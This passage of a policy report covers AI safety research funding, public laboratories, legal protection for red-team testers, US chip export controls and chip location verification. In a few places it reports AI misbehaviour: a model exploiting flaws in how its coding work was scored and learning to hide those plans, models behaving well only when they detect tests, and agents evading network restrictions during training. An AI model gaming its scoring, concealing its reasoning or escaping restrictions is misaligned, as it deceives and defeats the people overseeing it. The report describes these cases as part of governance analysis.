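A quota counted in people would work badly under these conditions. Suppose a company has 1,800 capability researchers and 200 safety researchers, a safety share of 10%. It then hands most capability research to agents and keeps only 400 of the capability researchers. Its safety share rises to 200 out of 600, or a third, although it has not expanded its safety work and its capability research may be moving faster.

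Money is a better measure, but automation also changes how much research it buys. If agents make safety projects ten times cheaper, a fixed budget pays for ten times as many, and the company may run out of good projects before it has spent the required third. It would then have even more reason to relabel other work as safety research. Computing power is the best measure for automated research because it is what the agents mainly use. However, a company could fill a computing quota by running agents on failures that already have good benchmarks.

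Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers can already measure. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test might score perfectly on all ten. Finding such a problem requires new ways of measuring behaviour, and the study provides no evidence that agents can invent them without human help. A quota would therefore do the most good if it reserved some money and computing power for problems that have no benchmark yet.

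## Public programmes and shared laboratories for safety research

Even a strict quota, such as the proposed one-third share, would leave AI companies in charge of safety research. Governments could instead pay for the research or do it themselves, and could choose problems with no commercial value. Researchers and officials have proposed a joint international laboratory, large national programmes, and grants that come with computing power and access to models. By December 2026, governments had funded programmes and grants on a small scale, but nobody had built the joint laboratory.

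### The research agenda

The closest thing to an agreed list of research problems is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. It draws on comments from more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University, and divides the work into risk assessment, development and control.

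Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people plan a cyberattack with and without an AI system. The agenda also includes secure facilities for outside testing, ideally where the tester cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the tests.

Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Even specifying the behaviour is difficult. Song and colleagues cite a model that wrote "let's hack" and then exploited flaws in how its programming work was scored. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

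Control means monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when it misbehaves. It also includes monitoring interactions among many AI systems and preparing society for failures. In the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made this preparation, or societal resilience, a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. They also prioritised research on models that recognise when they are being tested, and on checking the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI.

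Bengio and colleagues add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The developers lacked a strong enough reason to use those methods, so better research would not have helped.

### A joint laboratory on the model of CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, dates from 1954. Its member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Frontier AI also needs very expensive equipment, so people often cite CERN as a model for AI projects, but their plans differ widely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several, including a laboratory that would apply AI to medicine and clean energy, and a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study only how to understand and control AI.

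The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 is of the second kind. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments, AI companies and civil society groups set up the project, probably led by the United States and Britain at first.
2. The project acquires large amounts of computing power and negotiates access to leading developers' models.
3. It recruits leading researchers, some of whom keep a post at an AI company.
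4. It publishes its safety findings for everyone. It could license inventions with commercial value cheaply to member states, which would give them a reason to join.

*We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* (Time, 2023) proposed a much stricter plan. A laboratory called the Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would do high-risk research on advanced AI, and it would be illegal for anyone else to do so. Governments would have to enforce this ban, whereas Ho and colleagues' project could start without one.

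The most detailed budget is from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. *CERN for AI* proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years, mostly because the laboratory would need competitive computing power to build its own trustworthy AI. That is at least €10 billion a year, compared with roughly €1.3 billion for CERN.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has also called for a CERN for AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025 she announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models. These would increase Europe's computing power, but they are not a research institute. A Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Critics in Science|Business' *The European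 Commission is playing with words* still want a single pan-European research centre.

The EU has also planned a Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) to help scientists use AI. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the EU designs it well. The laboratory is still a proposal, and one obstacle is that its supporters disagree about its purpose. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different concepts that share the name, so a government can endorse a CERN for AI without committing itself to safety research.

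### National programmes

A single government can act faster than several acting together. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development, with safety as one item among many. Congress has not provided that much. Britain has funded Safeguarded AI, a much smaller programme devoted to safety and run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at £59 million.

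Safeguarded AI began in 2024 with the aim of making AI prove that its work is safe before anyone uses it. For a power grid, the process would be:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They set a safety limit, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
3. An AI system designs a controller for the grid and produces a proof that the controller stays within the limit.
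4. A small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects the controller if the proof fails.

Because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, the method does not require people to trust the AI that found it. Its main weakness is the first step, in which engineers build a mathematical model of the grid. The proof applies only to that model, so if the engineers left out a type of failure, the proof gives the real grid no protection against it.

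ARIA planned to spend £18 million on a team that would train specialised AI for this work, but it cancelled the competition for the money in November 2025. The programme's director at the time, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. He had expected to reject every applicant. The money went to the proof-checking tools instead.

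The original plan also aimed to build political agreement that powerful AI should act only through such a "gatekeeper". His successor, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now focuses on securing software and infrastructure, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In September 2026 it was still taking applications for cybersecurity projects. ARIA was right to drop work that industry would do anyway, but the gatekeeper was meant to stop companies from deploying unsafe models, and secure software does not do that.

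### Grants and computing power for outside researchers

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. Successful applicants receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and can also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and advice from UK AISI's scientists. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

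The fund totalled about £27 million ($34 million), less than a tenth of the $360 million of computing power that Anthropic may have used for safety research in half a year. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects win funding. Even so, the people running a fund may hesitate to support research that would embarrass the companies it depends on for money.

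The government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". The institute expected to offer other academic grants, but no law requires it to offer them. A doctoral project takes three or four years, so researchers cannot plan a career around a fund that may run only once.

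In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on safe learning systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. It has since put more effort into access to computing. In January 2024 it began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, data, software and training. The pilot relied largely on contributions from agencies and companies. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

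The CREATE AI Act would establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024, Axios reported, but it did not pass before that Congress ended. The research title of the Great American AI Act later included NAIRR, along with testbeds and "grand challenges", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

After the sponsors split up that draft, the research provisions went to the Science Committee. The committee approved ten AI bills on 25 June, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026). Saxena later gave the number as eleven and the month as July, possibly counting parts of the package that went to other committees. The ten included the CREATE AI Act, the AI Security and Innovation Act and the NSF AI Education Act. According to House Science Committee Republicans,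 the NSF AI Education Act would pay for scholarships and fellowships, and the committee approved it by 33 votes to 0.

According to Roll Call (2026), Obernolte argued that without NAIRR, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. That is a good reason to widen access, but NAIRR would serve AI research of every kind, including work that makes models more capable. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, shortly before this Congress ends.

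### Legal protection for testers

Some useful safety research needs little money but carries legal risk. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, and the developer's terms of service usually forbid such requests. The developer can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would take no legal action over good-faith research if the researcher followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close the researcher's account. Each promise is much less useful without the other, since a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit but locked out of the model still cannot finish the study.

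In early 2024 several large developers protected some security research, but Meta and Anthropic kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so they could withdraw protection after an embarrassing finding, which is when the researcher would need it most. The companies also have a legitimate reason for caution, because a request for help with a pathogen looks the same whether it comes from a scientist or a terrorist, and anyone can claim to be doing research. Universities or a public body could vouch for researchers in advance, and an independent panel could settle disputes about good faith.

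A company's promise also binds only that company, so a prosecutor or another firm could still act against a tester. Legislation could offer broader protection, but it would have to address the obstacles testers actually face. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety testers from the law against bypassing digital locks, largely because their main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which that law does not govern.

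### Could a shared laboratory spread dangerous capabilities?

Researchers with close access to a frontier model could steal its weights, train another model on its answers to imitate it, or learn how to build one like it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a joint project could spread dual-use technology in this way and weaken companies' incentive to do their own safety research.

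The risk of theft depends on how the laboratory shares its models. Suppose each site that holds a copy has an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year. With a copy in each of 20 member countries, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, compared with 1% for a single central site. A laboratory should therefore bring researchers to the model, and let most of them query it without giving them access to the weights. Ho and colleagues suggest similar precautions, as well as restricted membership. But a laboratory that excludes China to protect its secrets would have less influence on Chinese developers.

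Much safety research involves no dangerous secrets. Song and colleagues compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share despite being competitors, and suggest that rivals could share risk thresholds and verification methods. They treat techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities as more sensitive. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill that, according to Saxena, would let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety metrics and test protocols. Such cooperation does not require a shared building or an exchange of model weights, so it could begin well before a joint laboratory opens.

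### Can public pay compete with industry?

UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. It has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offers them priority access to leading models and a chance to influence policy, which a university cannot easily match. Its hiring record is good evidence that a public body can recruit strong researchers, but not that it can keep them.

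A large laboratory could pay researchers more. If it employed 500 researchers at €1 million each, their pay would come to €500 million a year, or 5% of the €10 billion that the Centre for Future Generations' plan would cost. Computing power would remain the main expense. The harder obstacle is political, because few governments would let a public researcher earn many times a minister's salary. Small grants cannot support such salaries for long, since the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 would pay one such researcher for about six months.

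Successful recruitment could also do harm. Ho and colleagues worry that a project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models. They suggest joint appointments, which would reduce this loss, but a researcher still paid by a company is less independent.

### What researchers can do without frontier models

OpenAI argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, but that outsiders can test ideas that don't fit any company's plans. So the Alignment Project funds work in fields such as game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. If the average grant were spent entirely on chips at $2 an hour, it would buy about 0.3% of the computing needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Grant holders therefore have to use models that someone else has trained, which limits research in some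 subjects more than others.

| Research | Access needed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and mathematical proof | Little or none | Universities |
| Capability tests and attacks on safeguards | Queries to a current model, and permission to attack it | Outsiders with legal protection |
| Study of a model's inner workings | Weights, though not always the newest | Outsiders, on open-weight models |
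| Behaviour of unreleased models in training and internal use | Weights, logs and staff | The developer, or evaluators inside it |

Open-weight models make much of this research possible. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab began offering up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on these models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Methods that work on them may also work on larger models, as the fixes from Anthropic's automated researchers did.

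Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model 12 months behind can complete tasks only one-eighth as long. Some behaviour may not appear at all in the weaker model, and a fix that works on it may fail on a system that is better at recognising tests. OpenAI's agents began evading network restrictions during training, months before anyone outside the company could have studied them. To investigate cases like that, a public laboratory would need access to unreleased models as well as money.

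## Limits on selling AI chips to China

Chip controls, which affect who can build a frontier model, have been put into practice more than the other three kinds of proposals. American exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and US authorities have punished companies for breaking this rule. Two bills would strengthen the controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put limits on chip sales into law, making them hard for a president to relax, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. Both bills were still proposals in early December 2026.

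### How a chip control works

Export controls cover chips that meet a performance threshold, and exporters need a licence to sell those chips to specified countries and buyers. Officials review licence applications under a set policy, such as a presumption of denial or a case-by-case decision. To enforce the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security can fine an exporter or put a buyer on the Entity List, and courts can impose prison sentences of up to 20 years for deliberate violations.

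The US threshold uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length b is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually process twice as many numbers per second when each is half as long, and multiplying by b cancels out this difference.

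Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023, performs about 494.7 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 74 trillion:

2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

The October 2023 rule covered every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more needed a licence if their density was at least 1.6, as did chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density was at least 3.2. The H20 met neither test because its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 was just below 3.2.

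Nvidia had cut the H100's processing performance by 85% to bring the H20 under the rule's limit. But it raised the speed at which the chip reads its memory, which the rule did not limit, from about 3,350 to 4,000 gigabytes a second. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed than on processing, so the H20 was much more useful for that than one would expect from its TPP.

### Four years of reversals

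The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the data exchange speed to 400 gigabytes a second on two versions, the A800 and H800, and left their processing performance for AI almost unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which surprised many American developers, on 2,048 H800s. The 2023 rule dropped the data exchange speed threshold, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

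In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. It changed its mind in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to control chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, let 18 close partners buy freely, kept China and other arms-embargoed countries cut off, and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. The standard limit per country through 2027 was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. It formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The replacement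 requires licences for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, with exceptions, and for some overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

The largest reversal came in December 2025, when the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and more memory. The government would take 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. A January 2026 rule set the terms, including case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. Among other conditions, an exporter could send China no more than half as many chips of a given type as it sold in the United States. The department had shown Nvidia the proposed conditions, and Nvidia passed on comments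 from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the intended customers. The Straits Times reports that it is unclear whether officials adopted any of them.

By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped, according to the licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Nvidia has since said it stopped selling H200s to China. Congress would not have to vote for the United States to stop permitting chip sales to China or for Nvidia to resume them.

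### Controls on the models themselves

The Diffusion Rule also contained the first general export control on AI models. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but did not cover open-weight models. Weights are much harder to control than chips because a thief can copy them over the internet without going through customs. The department never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

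Anthropic says the government used export controls in June 2026 to make it suspend access to two models. The Commerce Department can require an export licence by writing to a single company, as it did to Nvidia over the H20 chip. Now that the general control on model weights is gone, such a letter is probably the quickest way to restrict a model again.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress came close to limiting chip sales in the previous year's defence bill. The GAIN AI Act, from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have put American buyers first. To get an export licence for an advanced chip, a chipmaker would have had to certify four things, listed by Mondaq:

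1. It had offered the chips to American customers first.
2. It had no backlog of American orders, and did not expect the export to create one.
3. It was not offering foreign customers better prices or terms.
4. Foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home market.

As long as demand for AI chips exceeds supply, few manufacturers could truthfully make the second statement, so the act would often have worked as a ban. Its text in the Congressional Record (2025) would also have made it US policy to deny export licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

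The Senate passed its defence bill with the act included by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House bill had no similar provision, and negotiators dropped the act from the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries a statement from Banks, says the January rule on H200 sales adopted the act's core principles. The rule's condition tying sales to China to sales in the United States does resemble the act, but the department wrote that condition and can remove it.

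### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks and Warren are now backing a broader bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first version, and the committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) and the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) share most of their provisions.

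| Provision | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that need an individual licence | Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and weaker ones with high density or fast memory or connections | The same |
| Chips that Commerce must always refuse | No permanent category | TPP of 21,000 or more, density of 21 or more, or a chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reaches the older limits |
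| Notice to Congress before a licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September |
| Power to block a licence | A joint resolution of Congress | None |
| Existing licences | They end at once | They end at once |
| New licences | None until 14 days after Congress receives a national strategy | The same |
| Trusted American companies | They can send chips to most other countries without a licence if they keep ownership and control | The same, with added checks on customers |

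The licence requirement would also cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Before approving a sale, the department would have to certify that the buyer does not support China's military, that American customers can still get enough chips, and that the United States keeps its lead in installed computing power. Trusted companies would have to keep most of their computing power at home.

The Senate version would not permanently ban the H200, because its TPP of about 15,830 and density of 19.4 are just below both limits for the chips Commerce must always refuse. But a new chip with the same performance would be illegal to sell to China, because it would have come on the market after 1 January 2026. Nvidia could therefore no longer design a chip just below a high threshold and sell it to China, as it did with the H20. The memory test would also bring the H20 under the licence requirement,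 although its TPP is below 2,400.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares the House version's 30-day review to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. But Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Notifying Congress may matter more than letting it block sales, since a company like Tencent might never have received approval for 150,000 chips if Congress had seen the application first.

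Ending existing licences would have a more immediate effect because it would cancel the approvals for all 880,000 chips. Neither version sets a deadline for the strategy that would end the freeze on new licences, so an administration could finish it in weeks to allow sales or leave it unfinished to prolong the freeze.

### The MATCH Act

China also makes its own AI chips, using foreign machines. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced type and has never had permission to sell it to China. Chinese manufacturers instead use an older type, deep ultraviolet lithography, and print the finest layers in several passes. The US can forbid American companies to sell such equipment, but the MATCH Act mainly targets ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New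 Momentum, Old Problems*.

The bill as introduced would have banned exports of deep ultraviolet machines to all of China, restricted five named Chinese firms, and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The version before the House committee in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives them longer:

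1. **From the first day**, US officials ask allied governments to restrict the key machines countrywide. They also ask them to presume denial for any equipment going to factories that make advanced chips, and to require a licence for repairs there.
2. **By day 90**, officials review which machines and factories to cover. They look for equipment that China cannot yet make in quantity and to a comparable standard.
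3. **By day 120**, they report to Congress on the talks.
4. **By day 240**, they certify that every allied supplier has acted, or list those that have not. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
5. **After that**, the United States applies its own controls to machines from the countries on the list. It can do so because these machines contain American parts or depend on American technology.

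If an ally later adopted matching rules, officials could lift the American rules, but they would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened its own. The act would expire after five years.

If the committee version became law on 1 January 2027, the deadline for allies would be 29 August, or 28 October with an extension. Chinese factories would have eight to ten months to buy whatever they could. Before any extension, officials would have to explain how they had prevented stockpiling, but no similar safeguard applies during the first 240 days.

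Repairs may matter as much as sales, since China already owns many of these machines and the manufacturer has to maintain them regularly. According to Eastland, the version cleared in December no longer bans such work outright but requires companies to get US permission. ASML has the most to lose, as it expects China to account for about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

### A permanent ban or 18 months?

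In July 2026 the Senate's version of the yearly defence bill included the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts, along with the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips. The House passed its version without them. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills. He was the last leader whose approval they needed. Eastland expected the combined text within days but was relying on unnamed officials' descriptions of it. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. His administration had suggested changes to the three bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

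Accounts differ on how long the ban on selling the most advanced chips would last. The Senate bill of April set no end date. In July the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) described a version that extended Trump's existing prohibition "for 18 months". Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that an updated version would ban these sales permanently, but Eastland reported two days later that the ban would last "at least 18 months". These accounts may accurately describe different drafts, and only the published text can settle the matter.

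An 18-month ban starting in January 2027 would end in July 2028, and the Commerce Department could then decide whether to sell Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. They would be well behind Nvidia's best by then, but a shipment of several hundred thousand could still support a frontier training run. Trump opposes selling them now, so the main effect of a temporary ban before he leaves office in January 2029 would be to prevent him from changing his mind while it lasts.

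### What the controls have achieved

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that roughly 140,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their estimates ranged widely, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, because there are no published sales figures for smuggled chips. If the middle estimate is right and all the chips were H100s, their combined processing performance equaled that of about 940,000 H20s.

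Later evidence supports the view that chips reach China despite the limits, but it does not show how many. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had been diverted to China, but said Nvidia had never sold them to a customer it expected to divert them. The Straits Times, citing Reuters, reports that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the military bought Nvidia H200 chips in October. Buyers of smuggled chips probably still lose time and money, because they pay more and cannot rely on Nvidia for repairs.

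China had 15% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, against 75% for the United States, according to figures the UN panel cited in July. The gap is consistent with the controls working, but it doesn't measure their effect, because American companies also spend far more on data centres and Chinese companies have good reason to hide clusters that contain smuggled chips.

**The lag of Chinese models.** In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023. Supporters of controls would like a longer gap, while opponents can point out that Chinese companies have kept up despite four years of restrictions. Neither side can show how large the gap would have been without controls. Chinese developers can narrow the gap by copying published methods and training on American models' answers,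 neither of which requires many chips. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

**Chinese chip production.** Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman. If all of them matched Huawei's 910C, which has a TPP of roughly 12,500, their combined processing performance equaled that of about 450,000 H100s. The 880,000 approved chips would have added almost twice as much if most were H200s. Huawei's shipments overstate what China can make alone because the company obtained a large stock of chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC cut off the supply in 2024.

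### Do controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

Mast argues that China cannot make advanced chips without foreign tools and probably won't be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). On this view, each year of restrictions leaves Chinese developers and the Chinese military with less computing power while AI is advancing quickly. Huang replies that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can grow and improve its products before selling them abroad. In July, Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

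Both American arguments can be true, but over different periods. As an invented example, suppose that without controls China would import 2 million advanced chips a year and make 500,000, with domestic output growing by 30% a year. Suppose that with controls it would import none, but its own output would grow by 80% a year. The controls would then leave China with fewer new chips in each of the first four years and more from the fifth, and with a larger total stock from the sixth. Forecasts about AI therefore affect the choice. Someone who expects the decisive advances within four years should favour the controls, while someone who expects them in fifteen has more reason to worry about Huawei.

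The example also shows why supporters want both bills. Chip controls without equipment controls give Chinese factories more customers and leave them able to expand production to meet that demand. If the MATCH Act kept growth in domestic output at 30% even after chip imports stopped, China would remain 2 million chips a year short.

Opponents have a precedent in satellite export controls. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US restrictions, and Congress relaxed the law in 2013. The Townhall article's author voted for the 1998 measure and now regards it as a mistake. The precedent applies less well to chips, because European companies could already build satellites, while no Chinese company can yet replace ASML. It is more relevant to suppliers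 in allied countries, which may try to remove American parts from their machines if the United States uses those parts to control their sales.

The self-sufficiency argument also assumes that China would slow its own programme if it could buy American chips. Recent evidence is against this. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, and when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. Huang could answer that Beijing learned from the earlier controls not to depend on Nvidia. If so, selling more chips now would do little to reverse that. Both versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have the government assess, as part of the strategy, whether access would lead China to reduce its efforts. That assessment would be more useful before a decision on a permanent ban.

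Townhall adds that foreign sales pay for American research. This objection is weak for Nvidia at present, since the company already tells investors to expect no revenue from China. It is stronger for American equipment makers such as Applied Materials, which has large sales in China.

A longer American lead would reduce the risks from AI only if developers used some of the extra time to make their models safer. A company a year ahead of its Chinese rivals could delay a dangerous model for six months and still be first, but it could also release the model on schedule. Supporters of chip controls who care mainly about safety therefore need a second law, such as one of the approval or audit bills, to make sure developers use the time this way.

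## Tracking chips and controlling rented computing power

A ban on selling chips to China leaves two gaps. A buyer in another country can resell its chips to a Chinese company, or keep them in a data centre at home and rent their computing power to one. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in November 2026, has faced questions about both.

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and later bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. It rented much of this to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed*, which relies on other outlets' reporting. The Justice Department is also investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but has brought no charges, and the company denies smuggling. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's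 Jensen Huang says his company has "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. An accurate count would answer the smuggling allegation but would not show who was using the chips.

Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 17 months after that, and the listing does nothing to retrieve chips the company already has. Malaysia's trade ministry may have more effect on those chips, since it said it would tell the country's data centres not to host or serve any of the seven listed firms.

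### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling often starts with a legal import. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2025 estimate of smuggled chips, describes the typical method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia buys the chips, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. A shipment can contain a handful of chips or 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security has too few staff to visit many of the buyers.

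Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in the country where its owner says it is. Satellite positioning would not work well because the signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip can answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, such as Kuala Lumpur, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
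2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip's key could have produced.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the message could have travelled in that time.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. No part of mainland China is that close to Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

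Congestion, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the delay, so a chip can seem farther away than it is, but cannot easily seem nearer. A radio link could make it seem nearer, because radio waves travel at about 300,000 km a second, faster than signals in cables. If a smuggler might have built such a link, a 10-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

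The server's position also matters. The area within 1,000 km of Bangkok includes the southern tip of China's Yunnan province, so officials using a server in Bangkok would need a faster reply or a second server in another direction to rule out China.

A fast reply proves that the chip's key is within the circle, but the chip itself could be elsewhere if a smuggler had managed to copy the key out of it. A small device in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China. A missing reply proves even less, since the chip may be broken, in storage or cut off from the internet for security. If 2% of 100,000 chips failed to answer, inspectors would have 2,000 to look for, which is still far better than not knowing which of the 100,000 to check.

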